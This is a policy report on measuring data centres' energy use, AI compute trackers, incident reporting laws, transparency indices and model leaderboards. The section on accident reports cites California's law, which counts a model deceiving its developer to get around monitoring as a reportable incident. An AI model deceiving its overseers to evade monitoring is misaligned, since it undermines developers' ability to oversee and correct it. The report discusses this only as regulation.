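Statistics Netherlands can measure data centres' electricity use without asking the operators, because grid operators meter each connection. It takes lists of data centres from sources such as the trade association and the enterprise agency, and looks up the names in the grid operators' connection registers. The registers record how much electricity each connection received and fed back, along with its capacity. Adding up the figures for the data centres' connections gives the total.

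An operator cannot lower that total by leaving a field blank. Swertz's slides list the method's gaps. It does not yet count in-house data centres, such as those of universities and hospitals, because the registered customer's main activity is something else. It also omits electricity that a site generates itself or receives through a private network. And because the method depends on recognising names, it could miss a data centre whose connection is registered to an unfamiliar subsidiary.

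Dutch data centres used 5,100 GWh of electricity in 2024, up from about 1,650 GWh in 2017, according to Statistics Netherlands (CBS) in *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. Nearly all of that growth came from sites that use at least 10 GWh a year. Smaller sites together used 358 GWh in 2017 and 373 GWh in 2024. Figures published on 18 November 2026 put the sector's use in 2025 at 5,664 GWh, or 5% of Dutch electricity, according to Dutchcowboys.

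The register's coverage of sites can differ widely from its coverage of electricity use. About 50 large sites used 5,289 GWh in 2025, an average of 106 GWh each, while the remaining 150 or so used 375 GWh, an average of 2.5 GWh. If only the small sites reported, the register would cover about 75% of sites but only 7% of the electricity.

Microsoft's Middenmeer site alone used about 21% of the sector's electricity in 2025. Its disclosure therefore raised the share of electricity use covered by public figures by about the same amount, though it barely changed the share of sites covered. A government that can enforce the disclosure duty on only a few operators each year would learn most by starting with the largest, which it can identify from the grid registers.

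Ireland's Central Statistics Office also uses meter data. Its *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026) reports that Irish data centres' quarterly electricity use rose nearly sevenfold, from 291 GWh in the first quarter of 2015 to 1,991 GWh in the last quarter of 2025. The series began almost a decade before the EU's first reporting deadline.

Meters cannot entirely replace the EU's reports. A meter at the edge of a site does not show how much electricity goes to cooling, how much water the site uses, or whether its servers are training AI models or storing photographs. Statistics Netherlands planned to produce a first indicator of AI's energy use in autumn 2026, and will need another source to separate AI's share from the totals.

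Dutch grid companies have figures for each data centre's energy use, but these are not public. When asked to share them with parliament, the minister replied that they were commercially sensitive and that grid companies gave them only to the supervisors who enforce energy-saving rules (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk*, 2026). Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told *NRC* that the companies could share the data if the government asked, and that political will was lacking.

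The minister thinks that totals, together with the grid companies' help, give governments enough information to plan energy infrastructure. That is reasonable for national planning but helps local politicians less. According to Techzine, local administrators did not know how much power the Middenmeer data centres used when authorities in North Holland were arguing over the route of a new high-voltage line and the site of a substation beside the data centres.

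### The 2026 rating label

The Commission has since decided to make a little more information about each site public. Under its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published in September 2026, each site that reports will receive an electronic label similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The EU's database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, and anyone will be able to look them up. According to Mondaq's legal summary *Data Centres*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine the regulation before it could take effect.

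They were still examining it in November. On 10 November the Spanish member Nicolás González Casares called in Parliament's industry committee for consumption figures for every site, which the label would not provide, according to *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*, a report in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. In an explanatory note in its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the European Commission said it would amend the confidentiality clause so that it could publish the labels. Each site's total electricity and water use would stay secret.

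The label grades sites from A to G on two ratios. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a site with no cooling or other overheads would score 1. Water usage effectiveness is the litres of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Under the July draft, a site needs a power ratio of 1.15 or less for an A and gets a G if its ratio is above 1.90, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) by the law firm Linklaters.

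A neighbour cannot work out from either ratio how much electricity a site uses. A site as large as Middenmeer could get an A while using hundreds of times as much electricity as a small site with a G. A site can also improve its power ratio by using more electricity. For example, if a site's servers use 100 GWh a year and its cooling and other overheads use 20 GWh, its ratio is 1.20. If the operator leaves idle servers running, and the servers then use 130 GWh and the overheads 24 GWh, the ratio falls to 1.18 although total use has risen by 34 GWh. Few operators would do this just for a better grade, because electricity costs money, but some might delay switching off old machines.

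The fixed boundaries between grades encourage bunching, as the blue-sky limit did in Chinese cities. An operator at 1.16 has a reason to save a little energy, or to reconsider which equipment counts as computing, while one at 1.30 has less reason to do either. The labels will be based on operators' own reports, and the Commission will not consider requiring audits until a review due by the end of 2028.

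Operators that do not report will get no label, and that may matter more to them than the grade. Linklaters expects banks, investors and public-sector buyers to use the labels in their decisions. An operator with no label could lose contracts, so operators would have a stronger reason to report than they do now. Sites still under construction will also be eligible for a voluntary label, so a developer could advertise a good grade before the building has used any electricity.

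The label could also provide a cleaner test of the effect of publicity than the Dutch reports. The Commission already holds confidential efficiency figures for the sites that have reported since 2024, and from 2027 it will publish grades based on the same kind of figures. Researchers with access to the database could see whether reported ratios improve once they become public, whether they cluster just below the grade boundaries, and whether the operators with the worst ratios stop reporting. Total energy use will stay confidential, so the label should affect it less, and it could be checked against grid companies' meter readings.

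Two things will complicate that test. Operators have known about the grades since at least March 2026, so they may have started adjusting their figures before publication. The Commission is changing several definitions at the same time, including which water counts, so some ratios will change even if nothing at the site does. It could remove much of the second problem by asking operators to report under both the old and new definitions for one year.

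## Public trackers of AI compute and AI deployments

The EU learns about data centres mainly from forms that operators fill in. The research group Epoch AI instead estimates the size of AI data centres from outside the sites and publishes its estimates for anyone to use. Other public sources on AI depend far more on the companies they describe. Researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose, a website ranks AI models by popular vote, and governments have begun to collect reports of accidents. Nearly all of these efforts started after 2022, so there is little evidence yet of how companies react to them, and this report relies partly on older cases.

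### Counting chips from the air

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group's staff find data centres, gather evidence about them and calculate their power and computing capacity. Staff learn of sites through company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

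Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the permit documents list their number and power. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity. Some companies also volunteer figures, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites that his AI company built around Memphis.

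Cooling is the most useful clue because a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Epoch's staff used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and width of its fans, and its floor space. They count the units at a site and calculate

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. They estimate the site's total power by multiplying IT power by power usage effectiveness at full load, the ratio on the EU's label. They assume a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless they have better evidence.

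The cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, was estimated at 210.5 megawatts (MW) from a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow given in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads).

The overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power, each chip draws 1,000 watts, and the overheads multiply that by 1.74. The building then holds about 57,000 chips. If each chip is about twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, together they equal about 116,000 H100s. With older chips that draw the same power but run at half the speed, the figure would be 58,000, and the building would look the same from outside.

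Epoch usually infers a site's chip model from who owns the site and when it opened, using separate estimates of which companies had bought which chips by the previous quarter. The chip estimate therefore relies on more assumptions about the owner than the power estimate, which is close to an independent measurement.

In principle, the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. Where Epoch had other figures for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of them, but staff had tuned the model on the same data, so the test is a little generous. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Staff once took air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers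 and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was implausible for a building of that size.

Using several sources for one site reduces this risk. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

### What the map leaves out

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI reports that the hub now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and that its share of world capacity was an estimated 46% on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The capacity outside the hub could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to more than twice the capacity inside it.

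Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and says that data centres below 100 MW are the easiest to miss and could together hold a lot of computing power. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. This makes the chips harder to count, much as enclosed burners make gas flares harder to count by satellite. Nothing suggests that Amazon chose the design for that reason, and Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips run hotter. AI developers also rent much of their computing power under secret contracts, so the map often shows where the chips are but not who uses them.

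Computing policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts much of this but finds images useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It also delayed the expected opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

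Aerial photographs of Colossus in Memphis revealed a more serious discrepancy. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Residents complained, xAI began removing turbines, and an image from October showed 12. Publicity may have brought about a real improvement, but the local utility was also connecting the site to about 300 MW of grid power that year, so xAI would have needed fewer turbines anyway.

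### Asking the operators

On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centre operators. The survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every American data centre with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at about 1,400.

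The agency would keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals, under a 2018 law that restricts such answers to statistical use and makes it a crime for staff to disclose them. Neighbours could not look up a site's answers, and a regulator setting electricity prices could not use them.

EIA's notice did not specify whether operators must reply. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, had told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the agency planned a compulsory survey after voluntary pilots in several states (EIA (2026)). The low response to an earlier voluntary trial suggests that compulsion matters. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* reports that 26% of data centres responded, less than half the rate for other buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* reports nine replies from 50 facilities (18%). The two figures would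 agree if about 15 of the 50 were ineligible.

Interviewers in that trial blamed security worries, the difficulty of finding someone to answer, and the fact that participation was voluntary. Fear of publicity is an unlikely explanation, because EIA promises its respondents confidentiality, a pledge it restated in its *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017). Making a survey mandatory also has risks. EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and stopped after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

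Texas has since produced the clearest comparison of developers' willingness to answer confidentially and publicly. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to 461 data-centre projects in September. The questions covered power, water, finances and ownership. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, and 95% of projects replied. It then asked the developers for permission to publish their answers on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December, six projects had agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

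About 95% of projects answered in confidence, but barely 1% agreed to let the public read their answers. Publicity explains only part of that difference, because the stakes also differed. The state had paused grid connections for large data centres until the audit finished, and ERCOT was going to report non-responders to the governor. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that developers had ignored the state's earlier questions about water. Developers that refuse publication face no comparable consequence, and some that have not agreed to it may still be undecided.

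ERCOT thinks developers mainly object to revealing exact locations, so it will now publish only the county. It refused to let them choose which other answers to release. If developers of many more projects agree to release their answers before the planned publication in January, location was probably the main obstacle; otherwise, they probably had other reasons.

### Records that utilities keep

American utilities, like Dutch grid companies, already hold data centres' meter readings. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that requires EIA to include computing sites in the form it collects from utilities. Federal regulators have also approved a rule requiring utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

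Utility records could add to estimates based on counts of sites. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern) describes a Harvard-led study that estimated the electricity consumption of 403 very large American data centres from their locations and building footprints. The 142 sites it found in Virginia accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, has estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. The 13-point gap does not measure what the study missed, because Dominion counted data centres of every size and only its own sales.

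### Accident reports that only officials read

Governments have chosen to keep reports of AI accidents confidential. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

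The office may share a report with the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymous summary each year. Few companies train models of that size, so readers might still be able to identify a company from a summary detailed enough to be useful. If a summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported. Members of the public can also send reports to the office, which gives it some check on the companies.

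The EU's AI Act works similarly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Officials must protect confidential business information and have no general duty to publish individual reports.

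Companies will most likely respond to these rules by reading the definitions narrowly, as self-driving car companies did in their old reports to California. Developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model "deceived" them and whether this "materially" raised the risk. Confidentiality gives companies less reason to read the terms narrowly, but they still have some because the state can fine them and its attorney general can sue.

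Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. Public counts like this draw heavily on news coverage, so they rise when journalists take more interest in AI as well as when AI causes more harm.

### Scoring how open companies are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on information that companies volunteer. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started it in 2023 to score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Ten companies scored between 12 and 54 that year, averaging 37. Bommasani told Fortune (2023) that they disclosed even less about data and computing power than his team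 had expected.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Both changes partly reflect differences in how the index was compiled. In 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit it, which probably raised scores. For 2025 they made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)).

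The four newcomers could account for much of the fall in the average score. If, hypothetically, they had averaged 20, the other nine companies would have averaged about 49, and the drop from 58 would be 9 points rather than 18. Some of the remaining drop would come from the stricter indicators. The researchers still concluded that companies had become less open. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

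The large developers scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that big companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publicity improves only the worst performers, and a company stops disclosing once others look worse. The scores fit this explanation, but a company that ignored the index could also score in the middle.

### Private tests and public rankings

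Developers have even more control over their place in rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, the website that became the best-known of these rankings, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena had let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

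Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true one. Errors of this size are plausible, since Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models and the scores differed by 17 points. New votes after the release would remove this inflation, but the early headline score gets the most attention.

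The site's operators replied that any developer could test as many models as it liked, and that choosing the best of several different versions is ordinary product development. That is a fair answer if the versions differ and the company releases the one it tested. But in April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place, and Meta released a different version, which ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

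Hiding weak private scores is selective disclosure, and publicity must be the cause, because a developer gains nothing from hiding them unless the ranking is public. It also distorts comparisons between companies. A small laboratory that submits one model gets its true rating on average, while a rival with 27 tries gets its highest rating, which luck tends to inflate.

### How much control does the subject have?

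A company that dislikes its published figure will usually respond in whatever way is easiest, which depends on how much control it has over the figure's source.

| Type of source | Examples | Control | Response to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Fans, turbines and substations in images | Very little | Real change at the site, or equipment that cameras can't see |
| Third-party records | Utility meters, chip sales | Indirect | Pressure on the record-holder to keep data secret |
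| Compulsory filings | Permits, EIA's survey if it becomes compulsory, incident reports | Considerable | Blank fields, redactions, narrow definitions, and bunching below thresholds |
| Voluntary statements | Press releases, transparency scores, model rankings | Nearly complete | Selective disclosure, then withdrawal |

The prediction for voluntary statements has the best support, since it fits both the ranking of AI models and China's long absence from the TOP500. For physical traces, xAI's turbines may be a real change, but no AI company is known to have redesigned a building to mislead a tracker.

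Researchers could look for bunching just below reporting thresholds. Developers will soon face thresholds of 1 MW for EIA's survey, 50 MW for the register of large loads, and 10²⁶ operations for California's law. The first sign of bunching would be a surplus of sites at 49 MW or of models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations.

An AI developer may also exaggerate its computing power to impress investors, and a data-centre developer loses little by requesting more electricity than it will use. By August, requests in the queue for the Texas grid totalled more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chairman of the state's utility commission said that much of it "will not actually come here". Filed plans are therefore likely to be too high, even where neighbours and campaigners give operators a reason to understate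 what they use.

### Redactions and non-disclosure agreements

Developers already hide a good deal from the public, but most of this secrecy predates the trackers. Many local officials have signed non-disclosure agreements that stop them from discussing a planned data centre. Economic development agencies have long used these agreements to keep competing towns from learning which sites a company is considering (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Developers also want to keep their financing, engineering designs and tenants' names secret. As a result, residents may learn about a project only after officials have agreed to tax breaks.

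The agreements themselves became a scandal in 2026. Microsoft promised in March to stop using them with local governments, after five communities in Wisconsin had signed them. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on a congressional committee questioned the practice, and OpenAI in the week of the November elections. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the promises. These cover only agreements between the company itself and public officials, though. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

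Redacted permits are harder to link to publicity. In March 2025 Fundamental Data applied for a permit to build a gas power plant for a data centre in Tucker County, West Virginia. The company blacked out much of the application, and state officials allowed the redactions on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Epoch opened its hub eight months later, so the hub cannot have prompted them. The company may have wanted to hide its plans from competitors, residents or both.

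An older case has the same ambiguity. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop the newspaper *The Oregonian* from learning how much water Google's data centres used there. The city gave up in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. The city had treated the figures as Google's trade secret, but it also had political reasons to avoid a public argument about them.

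Researchers could test whether trackers lead companies to redact more by counting the redacted pages in air-permit applications before and after November 2025, and comparing companies whose sites appear on Epoch's map with similar companies whose sites do not. Permits are among Epoch's best evidence, so more redaction would reduce its coverage, first for planned sites, which have no cooling fans to count yet.

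### A hypothetical tracker of 40 sites

In this invented example, a public tracker collects power figures from the operators of 40 AI data centres. In the first year all 40 centres report, for a total of 10,000 MW. The five largest account for 4,000 MW of this (1,200, 900, 800, 600 and 500). In the second year these five stop reporting, and the other 35 report 7,200 MW, up from 6,000.

Filings still cover 88% of sites, but the published total has fallen by 28% even though the sites that filed grew by an average of 20%. The table shows how several ways of filling the gap perform if the five sites that did not file also grew by 20%, and if they grew by 50% and perhaps did not file in order to hide it.

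| Method of estimating the total | Estimate (MW) | Error if the five grew by 20% (true total 12,000) | Error if they grew by 50% (true total 13,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the filings | 7,200 | −40% | −45% |
| Give each silent site the average of the others | 8,229 | −31% | −38% |
| Repeat the silent sites' last figures | 11,200 | −7% | −15% |
| Raise their last figures by the others' growth | 12,000 | 0% | −9% |

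Filling in missing data with the average of the other sites is common, but it works badly here because the sites that stopped reporting are the largest. Their last reported figures are much better evidence, though they become more outdated each year.

An independent estimate of the total can limit the possible figures for sites that stopped reporting, without guessing why they stopped. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) builds a national estimate from shipments of computing equipment, without asking any operator. Suppose a similar method puts the true total for the 40 sites between 11,000 and 13,500 MW. Subtracting the 7,200 MW in the filings leaves between 3,800 and 6,300 MW for the five sites that stopped reporting. If satellite images show that none of the five has removed equipment, they still have at least their old 4,000 MW, so they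 grew by between 0% and 58%. The true total therefore did not fall as the published total did, but this method cannot distinguish 20% growth at the five sites from 50%.

The independent total is uncertain by about 10% either way, but subtraction raises the uncertainty to about 25% for the estimate for the five, because the whole error falls on the missing part. The range for a single site is wider still. The largest could have anything from 1,200 MW to 3,500 MW, where the upper figure assumes that the other four have not grown.

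Two further errors would inflate the estimate for the five sites that stopped filing, and both would go unnoticed. If the 35 sites that still file understate their power by 5%, their reports fall 360 MW short, and the subtraction assigns that 360 MW to the other five. If the independent total includes data centres that were never on the list, the subtraction assigns their power to the five as well. The tracker's publisher should therefore show the limits as a range, name the sites that stopped filing, and report growth only for sites that filed in both years.

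### Publish now, publish later or tell only a regulator

Supporters of immediate publication want outsiders to be able to act on the figures. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA for its survey to hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of electricity costs, according to Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The totals that EIA plans to publish cannot show whether a particular company kept its promise, so holding companies to their promises would require figures on individual sites. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related case from history. Congress gave the government new powers to collect energy data during the shortages of the 1970s, and data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden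 Datacenters*) that insiders have a lot of proprietary data and most people do not.

Developers object that publication would endanger their sites and help their competitors. The security argument is weak for the locations of the largest data centres, which anyone can find on Epoch's map. It is stronger for the layout of a site's power supply and for smaller data centres that nobody has mapped. The commercial argument is strongest for figures that show how full a site is.

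EIA favours publishing totals, and Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope argued for them in Brussels. Totals encourage operators to answer, but they protect operators' data least where a few sites dominate. In a state with two large data centres, each owner could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. EIA normally withholds such totals, which would leave blanks for the states whose sites are largest relative to the state's size.

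Delaying publication, as is done with banks' LIBOR submissions, would suit information on how busy a site was or which customer rented it, but would not help with the site's address. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar delay for faults in AI models, in which outside researchers would report a fault through a coordinated system that gives developers a chance to fix it before the details become public.

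Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues support a confidential tier. In 2024 they suggested that governments collect reports on large-scale use of computing power, and they warned about leaks of sensitive data. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule that September, with quarterly reports from the owners of the largest computing clusters. The rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. California and the EU chose a confidential tier for accident reports. The 95% response in Texas is the best evidence that operators will answer a regulator that has something they need.

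Confidential reports help only if the regulator acts on them, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. They can also leak, as the Dutch register of short positions did. For accidents, a regulator could reduce the first problem by publishing an account of what went wrong without the company's name, as NASA does with pilots' reports. But with so few large developers, the name would often be easy to guess.

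The evidence supports a different rule for each kind of information. The location, owner and power capacity of a large site could be published immediately, since images and permits already reveal most of this. Its electricity use could be published a year later, using utility meter data so that the operator cannot omit it. Chip counts and customers' names could go only to a regulator. The year's delay is the weakest part of this scheme, because no one has tested whether it is long enough to satisfy operators or short enough to be useful to nearby residents.

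Whichever rule a publisher chooses, it can also name those who refuse to make their answers public. This reveals no trade secret, and it lets readers ask why a site is missing. ERCOT has decided against it. KEDT reports that the Texas authorities will not release a list of the projects that declined, so it will be hard to tell a developer that refused from one that ERCOT never asked.
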